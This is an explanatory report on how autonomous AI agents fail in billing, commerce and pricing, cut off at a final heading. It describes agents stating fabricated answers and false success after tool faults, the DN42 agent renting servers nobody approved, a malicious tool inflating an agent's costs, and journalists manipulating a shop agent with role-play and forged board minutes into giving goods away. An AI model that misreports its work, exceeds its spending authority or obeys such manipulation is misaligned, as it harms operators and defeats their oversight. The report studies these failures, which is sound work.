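# How autonomous AI agents fail at scale in billing, commerce and pricing: compounding errors, poisoned data and unintended price exploitation

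## How one agent's error becomes many

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as databases, payment systems or email. Each request to a tool is a tool call, which may cost money or change a record. If an agent gets a sum wrong, it may send a customer an incorrect invoice, whereas a chatbot would only display the wrong answer. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its instructions. Operators in billing, commerce and pricing like agents because they work fast and don't need anyone to approve each step, but this also means a small mistake can grow into a large loss before anyone checks.

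By late 2026 agents do a fair amount of routine bookkeeping. Intuit, which makes QuickBooks, offers agents that create and send invoices and reminders, categorize transactions and help with reconciliation (checking the ledger against other records, such as bank statements). *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that 67% of finance teams already run AI of some kind in accounts payable, while 39% have built the operating model to do so at scale. Companies are much slower to let the software act alone. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) found that 80% of finance teams use generative AI to manage cash flow, up from 16% a year earlier, but only 5% use agents for it, down from 6% in 2025.

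Consumer shopping is at an even earlier stage. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" in November 2026 that lets agents pay through American Express, Visa and Mastercard within limits the customer sets. Visa had sent 22 shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Agents have spent little so far. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, citing the *New York Times*, reported that agents placed about $20 million in orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year before.

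### The arithmetic of long tasks

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and any wrong step spoils the result, it completes an n-step task correctly with probability p^n. At p = 0.95, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. Trade articles often use harsher examples, such as the AI Accelerator Institute's, in which 85% reliability per step gives about a 20% chance of success over ten steps.

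*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that a small improvement in per-step accuracy can make an agent useful for tasks many times longer. The task length at which success drops to one half is ln(0.5)/ln(p), rounded up, which gives 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999.

Both readings leave out self-correction, where an agent notices a mistake and fixes it. Sinha and colleagues say they assume no self-correction in this calculation, and only for illustration. To include it, let r be the share of wrong steps that the agent fixes before they do any harm. A step then ends well with probability p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, this probability is 0.99, and all 20 steps succeed about 82% of the time instead of 36%.

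So a great deal hangs on r, and there is at least one measurement of it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, went through 1,259 records of agents at work on websites, documents and spreadsheets, and marked 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The rate was 54.8% on general computer tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Putting those figures into the formula, with p still at an assumed 0.95, gives the middle rows here:

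| Repair rate r | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.0% | 36% |
| 0.328 (web tasks, Duan and colleagues) | 96.6% | 50% |
| 0.548 (computer tasks, Duan and colleagues) | 97.7% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 99.0% | 82% |

The models in those records date from 2025 and early 2026, so current ones may well repair more errors. Repair is likely to be less common in billing, though, because a payment is harder to undo than a browsing mistake. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the error and reopened the airline's page. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions among irreversible actions, together with deleting data and sending messages. An agent may recognise a wrong payment one step later and still have no means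 of getting the money back, in which case the error does not count towards r.

### Silent failure

Repair also needs a signal that something went wrong. A silent failure produces no such signal, because every system involved reports success even though the result is wrong.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools to measure how the agents coped. They ran four agents through 2,100 attempts at multi-step tasks with real files and databases, and planted a fault in each attempt. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended with the agent stating a wrong answer as fact. In one run, a tool returned only half of the rows, but the result looked like a normal table. The agent added up those rows correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

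The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When the tool returned partial data without reporting an error, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When the computer refused access, 78.1% ended in an honest report of failure. Agents seldom rechecked data that seemed to arrive normally. In 91% of runs where a fault had truncated or garbled the data, they repeated the request at most once. The four agents included two older open models and none of the strongest systems of late 2026, but the best of the four still made up answers in 27% of the runs with partial data.

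If a fifth of an agent's errors are silent and it repairs all the others, its repair rate r is 0.8. The 20-step task then succeeds 82% of the time, and all the remaining failures are silent. As an agent gets better at fixing the errors it can detect, silent errors make up a larger share of those that remain.

Agents often report a suspect result even after being warned about it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers faults of this type in 15 real APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from one another. Agents without protection gave wrong answers in 74% of the faulted cases. Agents warned that a result had failed a consistency check still reported the number in 64.4% of runs. Withholding the number reduced wrong answers to 1.7%.

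An agent's own account of its work is also an unreliable way for an operator to catch errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares what agents reported with the state of the underlying database on AppWorld, a test suite of everyday tasks in personal apps. Among agents that declare when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a declaration of success. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) tracked a personal-assistant system in live use with about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks and 22 incidents, Wu found at least 28 instances of an error signal that never reached a person in usable form, even though the system had 4,286 automated tests. Wu considers the worst instances to be those in which the language model turned an error message into fluent, plausible content and delivered it to the user. Because the study covers only one system over two months,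 it is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Does the error rate stay the same?

The formula p^n holds only if p is constant from the first step to the last, and researchers disagree about whether it is. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fitted data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, well. An agent would then have a half-life, as a radioactive isotope does, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Nine months later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord instead accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give task lengths for 99% reliability that differ by a factor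 of 20, and a billing department needs reliability closer to 99% than to 50%.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that such data cannot settle the matter. If some tasks are hard and others easy, each with its own constant failure rate, agents on the hard tasks fail sooner. The agents still running are then mostly on easy tasks, so the average failure rate falls even though no task became safer.

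Zhao then tested the more basic assumption that a step is equally difficult in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic with either 24 or 48 steps, and the first 24 steps were identical. The model got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Sinha and colleagues found that models also made more mistakes when the record of their earlier steps contained mistakes, although models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected. These are artificial exercises with small or older models, but they are a reason to distrust an error rate measured on 20 invoices and applied to a batch of 2,000.

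### Common-mode errors

The assumption that matters most for money is independence, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at the others. Suppose instead that the 20 steps, each still 95% reliable, all succeed or fail together. The task then comes out entirely right 95% of the time instead of 36%, but in the other 5% of cases all 20 steps are wrong. The average number of wrong steps per task is one either way, but correlation concentrates them in fewer, larger failures.

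Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the mean number of wrong invoices is 100 and the standard deviation is about 10, so nearly every batch has between 70 and 130. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 are wrong, perhaps because the agent read the wrong tax table, and a 99% chance that none are. The mean is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 995. This is a common-mode error, in which the same mistake occurs everywhere at once. It arises when many agents, or many runs of one agent, share a model, a prompt or a data source.

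Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, a student prize essay on AI in companies, uses a standard formula that covers the whole range. For N decisions, each wrong with probability q, and an average correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the number of errors is

N q(1 − q) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0 or ρ = 1, this gives the two invoice cases. Even a correlation of ρ = 0.01, which would be hard to detect in practice, raises the standard deviation to about 100, ten times its value when errors are independent.

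Hatmi also simulated a company of 200 people who rely on the same AI. Average errors fell by 38%, but the worst quarterly losses rose by 56%. Those percentages depend on parameters Hatmi chose, and the essay presents the exercise as a stress test. The direction of each change, however, follows from the formula, because shared tools can lower q and raise ρ at the same time. Ordinary software behaves the same way. Hatmi's example is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024.

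A good track record is weak evidence against common-mode errors. An operator who runs the all-or-nothing batch once a month has a better than even chance of going five years without a wrong invoice. But these errors are very easy to catch if somebody looks, because every invoice in a bad batch is wrong and checking one is enough. With independent errors at 1%, a reviewer who samples 300 invoices will find about three. In either case, the reviewer has to look before the invoices go out. To catch a common-mode error, the reviewer also must not share the fault. A second agent with the same model and tax table would approve all 10,000 invoices.

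### Spread

Common-mode errors share one cause, but errors can also cause each other, as when one agent writes a wrong figure into a ledger and other agents use it. We can describe this spread with the reproduction number from epidemiology, R, which here is the average number of further errors that each error directly causes. One error causes R more on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original error, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). That is 2 errors at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99.

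When R is close to 1, a small change in agents' behaviour can greatly change how far an error spreads. Suppose three other agents read each wrong figure, and each has a 30% chance of accepting it and passing on a wrong figure of its own. Each wrong figure then leads to 0.9 new ones on average, so R is 0.9. If the chance of acceptance rises to 40%, R is 1.2, and the expected total of wrong figures is limited only by the number of agents and records within reach, or by a person halting the process.

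The total number of errors also varies widely around the average. If the number of further errors that each error directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, then at R = 0.9 about 41% of errors cause no others, but the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the mean. An operator could therefore see many errors die out harmlessly before one spreads through the whole system. For real agents, R depends on who reads whose output and how sceptically. Researchers have begun to measure this in experiments on chains of agents.

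### Feedback: the book about flies

An error needs a chain of agents to spread, but two programs are enough to make it grow out of control if each responds to the other. Neither has to be intelligent. The best-known example happened on Amazon in April 2011, long before language models set any prices. The biologist Michael Eisen observed it and described it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

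A researcher in Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million. Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rule behind each. Once a day the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

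If bordeebook starts at $100, profnath sets its price at $99.83, and bordeebook then moves to $126.84 and, after another round, to $160.89. Each daily round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so it rises 27% a day and doubles roughly every three days. Bordeebook's price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook, still following its rule, soon dropped to $134.97. If the sellers had started at about those ordinary prices, the loop must have run for some 40 days before Eisen's laboratory noticed it.

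Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, counted on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to buy the book elsewhere if an order came in. Prices rose because the product of the two sellers' factors was greater than 1. If bordeebook had used a factor of 1.001, the product would have been slightly below 1 and prices would have drifted down. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing only its own program, because the loop also depended on the other seller's. As Eisen pointed out, neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced. Even a crude one, such as a ceiling of $1,000, would have stopped the increases in the second week.

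Eisen records no sale at these prices, so the episode was harmless, unlike the runaway orders that cost the trading firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012. Eisen, a biologist, found the prices amusing, but an agent with authority to buy might have paid them.

### Where the first error comes from

Which checks might work against any of these kinds of growth depends on what started it. The agent may have made an honest error, such as misreading a field or adding up only half a table. Someone who carefully redoes the work from the same records will get a different answer and find the mistake.

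A second agent that checks the first one's work will not catch an error caused by corrupted data. If the price feed or the supplier's bank details are false, even a careful second agent reaches the same wrong result, and only comparison with a separate source will expose it. The data may have been corrupted by accident, or an attacker may have planted it for the agent to find.

In other cases the data are true and the agent follows its instructions exactly, but a price or rule allows an outcome its author never intended. A refund policy may pay out twice on one order, or a pricing formula may have no upper limit. Redoing the work and comparing sources find no error in these cases. They would have found none for the two booksellers either, because their programs read each other's prices and multiplied them correctly. The remaining defence is to check whether the outcome is plausible, for example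 whether a book about flies could cost $23 million.

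## Agents with authority to spend: a ledger loop, a cloud bill, surplus cans and a misdirected transfer

An agent with authority to spend can lose money by buying or sending the wrong thing. It can also run up the cost of its own work, because operators usually pay for language models, servers and outside data services by usage. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Matt Garman, head of the cloud computing provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), blamed unpredictable AI bills for holding back the adoption of agents. AWS had just added cost controls to Bedrock, its service for running AI models, according to Kelly's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026).

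The calculations for long tasks left out the cost of self-correction, but an agent that pays for every attempt can spend far more trying to fix an error than the error itself would have cost.

### The ledger loop

The clearest example comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report by Google Cloud's security business that draws on its investigators' field observations. Churchill (2026) retells the case step by step in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An international financial company was using an agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger, and the agent could read and change the company's billing databases. The agent reached a corrupted null value (a null marks a database field as empty) and called a formatting tool to deal with the record, but the tool failed.

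The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. The incident involved no attacker, and someone eventually caught it, though Churchill does not say who or how.

The tool failed openly, at least at the start, and the agent responded by retrying. That is often sensible, since many faults are temporary, such as a busy server. Suppose 90% of faults are temporary and each retry of a temporary fault has a 50% chance of working. After k failed retries, the odds that the fault is temporary are 9 × 0.5^k to 1, which is less than 1 to 100 after ten retries. An agent that stopped after ten would abandon only about one temporary fault in a thousand. A permanently corrupt record will never format, however, so an agent with no retry limit keeps going until something else stops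 it.

The figures imply more than four calls a second at about $3.30 each, which is a lot to pay for an attempt to format one record. Part of the reason may be that an agent typically sends the language model the whole history of its work at each step, and providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. If every attempt adds t tokens to the history, the model processes t × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n attempts. With t = 1,000, that is 55,000 tokens for ten attempts and about 5 million for a hundred, so ten times as many attempts cost about 92 times as much. Discounts for repeated text and trimming the history both reduce this. Churchill's figures don't show whether this explains the bill, because the expensive calls may have gone to some other paid service.

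Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem, because there was no adversary. That seems too strong, since testers can also damage an agent's data and break its tools, as Kaynar and colleagues did. A test with one corrupt record and a broken formatter might well have set off the same loop. Churchill is more convincing about permissions. If the agent had only been able to propose corrections for someone else to apply, it would still have wasted money on calls, but it could not have changed live data.

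The financial company is unnamed, so the story is hard to check. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers Mandiant's report, and Churchill relied on that coverage, so the three publications amount to one source.

### The DN42 scan

The second runaway bill happened in public and involved DN42, a hobby network whose members practise the technology that runs the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account. On 9 May 2026, an agent asked to join the network. Its operator, who used the name JertLinc, wanted an index of the network. The agent asked an administrator to handle the registration because its instructions prevented it from writing code in shared repositories. It also mentioned a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire. Members told it to read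 the registration guide and ask its owner for permission.

The agent later submitted its own registration request. According to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), it also rented five AWS servers for the scan, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory, although a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. No one approved the purchase or capped the cost. InfoQ (2026) adds that the agent set up load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, and repeatedly reapplied the template that described its equipment. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

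The five servers account for surprisingly little of this. At AWS's US list price of about $2.15 an hour for that type, they would have cost about $260 for the day:

| Item | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- |
| Five servers for 24 hours, at list price | $260 |
| Everything else | $6,270 |
| Total bill | $6,531 |

The rest of the bill could include load balancers, outgoing data and duplicate equipment. The whole bill would pay for about 25 sets of five servers running all day, so repeated use of the template could explain it if each use started new servers and left the old ones on. Outgoing data could also explain it, but only in huge amounts, because $6,270 buys about 70 terabytes at roughly nine cents a gigabyte. Lan Tian describes participants trying to waste the agent's outgoing traffic and to catch it in "tarpits", traps that feed endless junk to automated visitors. People baiting the agent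 may therefore have caused some of the cost, although the decision to rent oversized servers was an accident.

The task also had no obvious stopping point. DN42 takes its IPv6 addresses from a block of 2^120. Checking them all at a billion addresses a second would take about 4 × 10^19 years, so a practical scan has to start from a list of addresses known to be in use. An agent that responds to slow progress by renting more hardware could keep doing so for as long as its key worked.

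JertLinc asked the community for donations and argued for a refund, saying that the agent, not a person, had made the mistake. AWS reduced the bill to $1,894, about 29% of the original.

### Surplus cans

A loop can also produce goods nobody needs. In March 2026 CNBC reported that an AI-driven system at a beverage manufacturer had failed to recognise the company's products with their new holiday labels. The system treated the unfamiliar packaging as a sign of an error and kept triggering extra production runs. By the time the company noticed, it had several hundred thousand surplus cans.

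One plausible explanation is that the system compared a target with the number of cans it recognised. Suppose the target is 50,000 and the system recognises none of the cans with holiday labels. It orders 50,000, still counts zero, and orders 50,000 more. Because every batch has the same label, the count stays at zero, and after k rounds the company has (k − 1) × 50,000 cans too many. The surplus grows by a fixed number each round, so in the long run it grows far more slowly than the booksellers' prices, which rose by a fixed percentage, but each round still uses up metal, drink and factory time.

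The story came from John Bruggeman, chief information security officer at the technology services company CBTS, not from the manufacturer, which CNBC did not name. The report gave no date for the incident and no figure for the loss, so outsiders cannot check the story against accounts or stock records. It is also unclear whether the system used a language model. Software that inspects labels may use a much narrower image-recognition model, connected to an ordinary program that schedules production. The same report's story of an agent that began approving refunds too freely is similarly hard to check.

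The can story is believable because the fault is so ordinary. A new label changes the input without changing the product, and a system trained on the old label has no basis for matching the new one to the same product. Whoever approved the holiday design may not have known that a production system depended on the old one.

### Lobstar Wilde

Lobstar Wilde was an agent that traded cryptocurrency and posted on the social network X. Its developer, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given it a wallet with about $50,000 and the goal of turning this into $1 million. In February 2026 a stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, supposedly to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent decided to send LOBSTAR, a token named after it, instead. It tried to send about 52,000 tokens but sent about 52.4 million, roughly 5% of all LOBSTAR in existence.

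Many news reports blamed a misplaced decimal point. Blockchains store a token amount as a whole number of tiny units, and a program has to use the right number of decimal places when converting it. A mistake of three places multiplies a payment by 1,000, which fits the two figures well.

Pash instead said that the agent had crashed and lost its working memory, including its record of the large stock of LOBSTAR already in its wallet. After restarting, it sent the whole stock, mistaking it for a small balance. If so, the factor of about 1,000 is a coincidence. A decimal error would have produced a payment of exactly 1,000 times the intended amount, whatever the wallet held, whereas Pash's explanation implies that the payment equalled the wallet's full balance. The agent posted afterwards that it had given away everything it held, which supports Pash's explanation, though an agent's description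 of its own mistake is weak evidence.

The two explanations call for different repairs, and fixing one error would leave the agent open to the other. A developer can find a decimal error by testing transfers of known amounts. To prevent the error Pash described, the agent would have to read its balance from the blockchain before each payment instead of relying on memory.

News reports valued the tokens at anything from $250,000 to $442,000, depending on the price they used. At the same prices the intended gift was worth between about $250 and $440. The recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000, because a sale this large pushes the price down. Many such tokens trade through automated pools that hold a stock of the token and a stock of a more widely accepted currency. In the most common design, the product of the two stocks stays constant. Someone who sells Δ tokens into a pool that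 already holds x then receives only a fraction

x/(x + Δ)

of their value at the starting price. The recipient got between 9% and 16% of the paper value. If all the tokens had gone into one such pool at once, with no other buyers, the sale would have been between five and ten times as large as the pool's own stock of LOBSTAR.

Pash's agent could not have sold its stock quickly for $442,000 either, so $40,000 is a better guide to its immediate loss than the headline figures. Selling slowly might have raised more, but the price might have collapsed first.

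### Making agents overspend on purpose

The ledger loop was an accident, but someone could cause one deliberately to make a profit or harm a competitor. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could raise an agent's costs while leaving its answers correct. The hypothetical attacker controls only a tool that the agent uses through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs. The attacker cannot alter the model, the agent's instructions or the user's request. Before returning the real result, the malicious tool prolongs the conversation and gets the agent to write long messages.

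The researchers tried this on six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, with 464 requests from two standard tests of tool use. Each request normally needed one tool. Mistral Large had the largest proportional increase, with its average output on one test rising 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. Seed-32B had the smallest, about 66-fold, from 1,298 to 85,037. It wrote more under attack than Mistral Large did, but its multiple is lower because it normally writes more. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, the 658-fold increase raises the cost of a request from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. An attacker would need about 87,000 such requests to match the ledger bill.

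The size of the increase also depends on the experiment's limits. The researchers capped each model reply at 16,384 tokens and let the attack run for about six tool calls, so the ceiling was about 98,000 tokens. The attacked agents averaged between 57,000 and 90,000. Limiting the length of each reply therefore does little to control the total if the agent can reply many times. An earlier attack that added a decoy problem to the request, and worked within a single reply, reached only about 13,000 tokens.

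Most tasks still succeeded under attack. Depending on the model and test, between 76% and 96% of attacked requests produced both the long exchange and a correct answer, compared with a success rate of 84% to 100% without an attack. The largest drop, from 95% to 76%, was for a version of Llama trained by DeepSeek, so some operators would notice a decline in quality. Others would see almost no sign of the attack except the cost, because the customer would still get the right answer. Operators who run models on their own machines would have other signs, since energy use rose by roughly 100 to 560 times and unrelated work on the same hardware ran at about half its normal speed.

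Monitors that looked for unsafe behaviour flagged less than 3% of the attacks. This is unsurprising, because a long exchange with a tool contains no dangerous text. Limits on total tokens or tool calls restricted the cost, but the attack still used as much as the limit allowed. If an operator allowed 5,000 tokens for a request that normally takes 87, an attacker could still make it use more than 50 times the normal number.

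Zhou and colleagues ran all their experiments in a simulator with prepared tool responses, and none of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026. A newer model might flag a tool that repeatedly requests more text. It might also follow the tool's instructions more reliably, and reliable instruction-following is apparently why the attack worked so well on Llama 3.3 70B, which had the highest success rate under attack on both tests.

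### Speed, reversibility and outside limits

The four accidents differ most in how much time a person had to step in.

| Accident | Duration | Loss | Known recovery | Limit outside the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ledger loop | Under an hour | About $50,000 and disrupted transactions | None reported | None that acted in time |
| DN42 scan | About a day | $6,531 | $4,637 taken off the bill | Expiry of the AWS key, days later |
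| Surplus cans | Not reported | Several hundred thousand cans | None reported | Factory capacity and materials |
| Lobstar Wilde | One transfer | Tokens that sold for about $40,000 | None reported | The wallet's balance |

The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour on average, so an operator who checked on it every hour could have stopped it after it had spent a few hundred dollars. Hourly checks could have missed the ledger loop entirely. No schedule of checks would have reduced Lobstar Wilde's loss, because it was complete as soon as the transfer went through.

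Speed matters less if someone can undo the damage. AWS reduced the cloud bill, but the operator could not have forced it to. No company controls payments on a blockchain, so once the network had confirmed Lobstar Wilde's transfer, only the recipient could return the tokens. The drinks company could perhaps sell its surplus cans late or at a discount, although their holiday labels would make them less appealing after the holiday.

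At least three of the agents worked within some outside limit, but nobody had set those limits to prevent this kind of accident. The AWS key would have stopped the DN42 agent when it expired, but a full week at the same rate of spending would have cost about $46,000. InfoQ points out that AWS's budget controls act on charges already incurred, while a rule against renting large servers blocks the request itself. Such a rule would have stopped the DN42 agent when it tried to rent its first server.

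A circuit breaker is a mechanism outside the agent that halts its activity when a set limit is crossed. The right limit depends on the type of accident. A cap on calls per minute would have stopped the ledger loop early but allowed Lobstar Wilde's single payment. A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have allowed the intended gift and blocked the actual one, provided that the program enforcing the cap looked up the token's price and number of decimal places itself.

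## Agents serving customers: discounts, refunds and fare rules

The AI agent Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens after a stranger asked it for money. Agents that serve customers get similar requests all day, for discounts, refunds and exceptions to rules. Their developers have trained them to be helpful, and the easiest person to help is the customer in the conversation. The operator, who pays for each concession, usually isn't there to object. An operator may also have to honour an agent's mistaken promise, as Air Canada did after a tribunal ruled on its chatbot.

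### A shop in Anthropic's office

The best-documented case is Project Vend. Claude's developer, Anthropic, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius could search the web and keep notes, and Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

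Claudius had instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but it lost money. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. An employee asked for one as a joke, and others joined in. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought many to sell for less than it had paid. Anthropic showed the decline in a chart but gave no figure for the total loss. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

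Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

Customers got much of the rest by asking. Claudius handed out discount codes, let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers, so the discount was effectively a price cut for nearly everyone. If an item costs the shop $3 and sells for $4, 25% off eliminates the profit.

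When an employee raised this, Claudius called it an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suggested two main causes. Claudius lacked proper business tools, including a good way to remember its dealings with customers, and its training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Better tools should stop an agent from selling below cost by accident, but they would help less when the agent knows the cost and gives the item away because a customer asks.

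### A manager with the same weakness

The second phase tested both ideas, but Anthropic changed many things at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of either. According to Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Its inventory system showed what it had paid for each item, and Claudius could compare suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also told it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either, which made its prices higher and its delivery estimates longer, but more realistic.

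The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic considered the required procedures among the most effective changes. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the giveaways. The effect on concessions was mixed:

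| Concession | Change after the manager arrived |
| --- | --- |
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The extra refunds may have cost more than the reduction in discounts saved. If every discount was 25% and every item had the same price, one full refund would cost as much revenue as four discounts. For every 100 discounts under the old system, the manager eliminated 80, which would save the value of 20 full-price sales. Tripling the refunds would cancel that saving if the shop had previously made just 10 refunds for every 100 discounts. Anthropic gave only the relative changes, so the net effect is unknown. The company suspected that the shop became profitable in spite of its manager.

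Seymour Cash, the manager agent, refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, even though its own rules required a profit margin of at least 50%. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too little. Anthropic attributed the manager's poor judgement to both agents running on the same underlying model, which makes it a common-mode error.

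Neither agent objected when an engineer proposed locking in a price for onions in January. Seymour Cash suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop. At either end of the range, one side would owe the other $60. The shop charged nothing for taking on this risk, so at best it could expect to break even. The contract would also have been illegal, because a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Seymour Cash cancelled the contract after another employee pointed this out.

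### Seventy journalists

Anthropic employees had some reason to go easy on their own company's shop. In late 2025, Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions in its newsroom for three weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports a starting balance of $1,000 and an $80 limit on any single purchase made without approval. Joanna Stern, who ran the test for the newspaper, described it in an article that To Vima republished.

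The first version, again on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved the order or the limit failed. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt, although the newspaper later returned the console.

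Persistent customers have an advantage because they need to succeed only once. If an agent has a 2% chance of giving in to each message, independently of the others, the chance that it gives in at least once over 140 messages is 1 − 0.98^140, or 94%. To keep that chance below 5%, the agent could give in to no more than about one message in 2,700. Real messages aren't independent, and Long could build on whatever had worked so far. One success was enough to change prices for everybody.

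The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash in charge, and at first refused price cuts and special orders. Long then produced a forged document stating that the business existed to bring the newsroom "fun, joy and excitement", along with minutes of an invented meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again.

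The forged board minutes exploited a different weakness from the haggling. An agent told to obey its board would be right to stop charging if the minutes were real, so a firmer attitude to discounts wouldn't have helped much. A call to Andon Labs would have exposed the fraud. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions as the conversation grew longer. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, said that the model also had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic's customers use.

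The journalists were trying to break the shop, so their success is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would manage it. The models are also old now. Later models have made good profits in simulated vending businesses, partly by fixing prices with competitors, as Tangermann reported in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. But ordinary customers can gain money by exploiting a shop, and they can share a trick that works.

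### The refund loop

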